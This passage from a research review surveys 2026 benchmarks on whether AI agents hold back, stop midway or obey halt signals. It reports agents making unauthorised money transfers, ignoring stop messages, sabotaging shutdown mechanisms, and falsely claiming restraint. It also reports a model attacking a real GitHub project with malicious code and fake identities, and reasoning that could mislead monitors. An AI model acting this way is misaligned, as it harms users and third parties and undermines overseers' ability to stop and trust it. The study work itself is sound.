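so random behaviour cannot average more than 25%. Language models generated the tasks and the environments. Three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed.

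Liu and colleagues score the record of tool calls as well as the final answer. A program checks whether the agent made any call it should have held back, and a language model judges whether the answer declines the task or asks for clarification. About half the tasks are only requests for information, so for those only the answer counts. In the tasks that called for restraint, agents held back and said so in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they held back but gave the user no clear sign that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, they neither held back nor declined, and in 2.6%, they acted and then declined the task in their answer.

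The last group has only 115 runs, but it is the main reason for checking the record. A judge who read only the final answers would have counted all of them as restraint, although 98 fail under the combined score. Checking only the tool calls would also cause errors, because an agent that silently gives up halfway leaves the same harmless record as one that stops for a good reason.

The 17 models date from May 2026 or earlier. The three below show how differently they behaved:

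| | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same overall score, but Opus was the only model that held back more reliably than it acted. An operator worried about irreversible mistakes would prefer Opus, and one who mainly wanted the work done would prefer Gemini.

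Within a given model, success at the version of the task that called for action had a very weak negative correlation with success at the version that called for restraint. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back than earlier ones.

### Stopping before acting and stopping midway

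In 166 of the pairs, the reason to stop is visible from the start, in the request or the list of tools. For example, a traveller might leave out the destination or ask for two things that cannot both happen. In the other 97, the agent discovers the reason only by using its tools, such as when a search shows that the next departure is full. Stopping midway seems harder because the agent has to notice that a result changes the task and then drop a plan it has already started.

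Liu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups. The kind of problem mattered more than when it became apparent. Average scores ranged from 67% when the agent lacked a suitable tool to 28% when pieces of evidence contradicted each other. A missing tool may itself help restrain the agent, since it leaves no easy way to carry out the request, whereas contradictory evidence doesn't make the request harder to carry out.

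In 74% of the failures on tasks where the reason to stop appeared midway, a tool had already returned the result that should have stopped the agent. The agent may not have registered what the result meant, which would be a failure of monitoring, or it may have understood and continued anyway, which would be a failure of control. Some cases suggest that the agent understood. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

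Higher stakes did not make the agents more careful either. They declined 63.0% of the tasks that would change something in the environment and 62.0% of those that were only requests for information, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

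### Acting against one's own results

The clearest test of control would have the agent itself produce the evidence that it should stop. *DMAIC-BENCH* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from industrial quality control, which has explicit rules about when an analysis is valid. For example, a capability index measures how well a factory's parts fit the specified limits, but only if the production process is stable. If a control chart shows that the process is drifting, the index is meaningless, even if it is calculated correctly.

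The benchmark has 97 tasks based on 15 industrial cases. The agent requests data, runs checks and decides after each check whether to continue, switch to another analysis or stop, without being told which check will fail. At 40 decision points, the researchers prepared both data that pass the check and data that fail it, so the correct choice depends on the data and not on the position in the workflow.

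Overall, 13 agents chose correctly 92% of the time when the data passed the check and 19% of the time when the data failed. In 272 of the decisions with failing data, the agent had reported a check result that the scorer could confirm, but it chose correctly in only 71 of them. In 174 cases, the failing result appears in the agent's own record before the analysis which that result ruled out.

Those figures come from a strict rule that counts running a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent later discards the result. Unlike cancelling a flight, running an extra calculation takes little effort and harms nobody. Human experts therefore read a sample of the final reports from 11 agents. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions with failing data, though the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 61%. By the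 experts' standard, agents decided correctly about 50% of the time when the data failed and 75% when the data passed, a gap of 25 percentage points. Under the strict rule, the gap for the same sample was 73 points.

At two decision points, a successful check meant that the agent should not go back and repeat earlier work, but agents went back in 23 of 39 cases. They seemed inclined to run whatever analysis was available, whether it was a later step or an earlier one, so "carrying on regardless" also does not quite describe their mistakes.

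### Why both error rates matter

Agents may continue because they assume that an unfinished task counts as a failure. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that an invalid analysis would earn no credit. The three agents below responded very differently. "Correct stops" includes switching to another analysis when that was the right choice.

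| | Correct stops, standard | Correct stops, with permission | Correct continuations, standard | Correct continuations, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

Even with permission to stop, only one of the 13 agents, Astra, got more than half of the stops right. Pressure to finish therefore explains part of the problem for some agents and very little of it for others.

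With permission, Astra stopped correctly much more often but made fewer correct decisions overall. Each full run of the benchmark contains 52 decisions where the agent should stop or switch and 248 where it should continue. Astra made about 29 more correct stops and about 37 fewer correct continuations, so its total number of correct decisions fell from about 215 to 207. The change is still worthwhile if a missed stop does more than about 1.3 times as much damage as a needless one, which is probably true for a program that can cancel flights.

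Adding the two rates also shows whether an agent has become more discerning or only more cautious. An agent that ignored the evidence and stopped with probability p would be right in a share p of the cases where it should stop and 1 − p of the cases where it should continue, so its rates would add up to 100%. Astra's add up to 105% without permission and 146% with it. This comparison is rough because an agent can also get a continuation wrong by choosing the wrong analysis, but a repeat of the experiment on 16 matched pairs supports it. Astra got both cases right in an average of 2.3 pairs without permission and 10 with it, while an agent that ignored the data could average at most four. Permission seems to have made Astra use results that it had previously computed but disregarded.

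Other wording had different effects. When the researchers stated the rules for each check without mentioning completion, DeepSeek's rate of correct stops rose by 25 percentage points to 44%, and its rate of correct continuations hardly changed. The same rules lowered Astra's rate of correct continuations by 42 points without clearly increasing its correct stops. Adding reminders during the task helped DeepSeek little more than the rules alone.

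In a smaller set of 16 genetics tasks, models sometimes acted on a failed check only when the instructions explained what it implied. With that explanation, three OpenAI models, including Astra, made the right choice in 62 of 72 decisions with failing data. In a comparison of first attempts, giving only the numerical thresholds lowered the score from 20 of 24 to 17. The whole loss came from one kind of check, where the score fell from four out of six to zero. The genetics tasks also differed from the industrial ones in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole difference between the two sets.

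### Learning from the actions not taken

It is hard to tell from an agent's log when it should have held back, because the log records only what followed from the action the agent took. If the travel program cancelled a flight and found no new seat, the log does not show what would have happened if it had searched first or asked the traveller. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested the alternatives. They saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each available kind of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, then let it finish the task as it chose.

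They gave each of the 3,115 outcomes a value,

y = s − λc − ηr

where s is success at the task, c is the cost of the interaction, and r records whether the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η set how much the last two matter. With λ = 0.2, the travel program's options might come out like this:

| | Success | Cost | Unauthorised change | Value |
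|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a seat first | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ask the traveller | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cancel first | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 |

Cancelling first is the worst option in this example, but it does not count as an unauthorised change, since the traveller asked for the cancellation. Its low value comes entirely from the failure to rebook.

The researchers used the outcomes to train a separate small model, called a controller, to predict the value of each option and rank the options. During a task, the controller chooses the kind of action and the agent fills in the details. If the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, the agent takes over for the rest of the task.

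The controller needed the handover to improve the agent's benchmark score. With the handover, it intervened at about 23% of decision points and raised the score by 0.034, compared with about 93% and a drop of 0.071 without it. One likely reason is that the training data show the effect of a single intervention followed by the agent's usual behaviour, so they are a poor guide to the effect of repeated interventions.

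On new kinds of task, agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025. The first two gains might disappear with a different selection of tasks. The experiments also did not show that the controller's learned choices were better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often. The labels were unstable, because the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the trials.

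More seriously, unauthorised irreversible changes became more common in every evaluation for which *Agents' Last Doubt* reports them separately. The controller made the agents somewhat better at finishing tasks but did not make them safer. Even a safer version would not show that the agent itself had learned when to hold back, because a second model would be restraining it, as in the robot with a supervisory attention system.

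### Does a running agent obey a signal to stop?

An agent that doesn't recognize on its own that it should stop might still stop when told to. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with a harmless task, checking a server's disk space, memory and running programs. After the first or second command, the agent was told that its operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. This notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation.

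GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the message when it was in the output. They mentioned it in all 20 trials where it was in the conversation, but still ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the message was in the command output. In a separate simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped every time, while each of the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of 20 trials. Overall, the six models stopped in 23% of trials.

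Munirathinam also tested a notice that agents saw on connecting to the server, before they had begun the task. It stated that the server was off limits to automated users. In 20 trials for each model, the results nearly reversed:

| | Withdrew at the start | Stopped midway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 80% |

A model's willingness to stay out is therefore weak evidence that it will stop once it has started. The two signals differed in wording and placement as well as timing, so timing may not be the only cause.

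An agent can also have a good reason to ignore such a message. Text in a tool's output may come from an attacker, and a model that obeyed every instruction there would be easy to hijack. This could excuse the agents that ignored a halt message in the command output, but it is a weaker excuse when the message was part of the conversation. The stakes were also low, since the remaining commands only read information. Munirathinam cites more worrying experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in one case up to 97% of the time despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

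A more reliable method is to have a separate program stop the agent. Munirathinam added one that scanned every tool result for the halt message and ended the agent's run when it found one. It worked in all 120 trials and never stopped an agent by mistake in 60 trials without a halt. This is expected because the program ends the run before the model can issue another command. However, it can stop only an agent that runs inside it, and only between tool calls, so it would act too late if the travel program had just cancelled a flight. A checkpoint before the call would act in time. According to the AGENTABSTAIN study, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose one that blocks a call when the agent lacks a clear instruction, a necessary check or the authority to act.

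### Do agents foresee their own restraint?

If agents knew when they would fail to hold back, they could warn their users or ask for supervision. A serious incident in 2026 showed that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from its stated judgement. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately makes its tests permissive, giving models access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters (*Incident Report*, 2026).

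*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model failed at first and then turned to a real software project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. When Anthropic later restarted the model from one point in the transcript, it launched the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs under similar conditions.

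In October, AISI published its analysis of why this had happened. Its researchers told Mythos that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, an Italian news report on the analysis, the model attacked no less often. Yet when the researchers asked it whether going ahead would cause harm, it often said yes.

The model's reasoning during the attacks helps explain the gap. It often wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated, and it hardly ever considered whether its actions might do harm. The model could thus judge the attack harmful when asked, but it seldom did so while working. Punto Informatico also reports AISI's warning that such mistaken reasoning can make a harmful action look innocent to anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning. Similarly, when researchers steered Qwen towards a tool call, its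 reasoning justified the call with made-up facts.

However, an agent can call an attack harmful without predicting that it would refuse to carry it out, so Mythos may have given a correct moral judgement without any view about its own future behaviour. The 115 runs in AGENTABSTAIN where agents acted and then declined the task are also ambiguous. Some of these agents falsely claimed to have held back, but an agent that cancels a flight and then asks which seat to book would fall into the same group without saying anything false.

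AGENTABSTAIN, DMAIC-Bench and the halt experiments recorded whether agents stopped without first having them predict whether they would, so they did not measure foresight. There is some reason to doubt that agents could make this prediction, since most of the models Binder and colleagues tested could not usefully predict their own answers without special training.

A direct test could use pairs of tasks like those in AGENTABSTAIN. A researcher would describe each task to the travel program, ask how likely it was to cancel before finding a seat, and then run the task many times. A program that always predicted restraint would look accurate on the tasks where it held back, but the pairs would also include tasks where it didn't. For comparison, another model would predict the program's behavior from the same descriptions and the program's past results. The prediction and the task would need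 separate conversations, because asking the program whether it would search first might remind it to do so.
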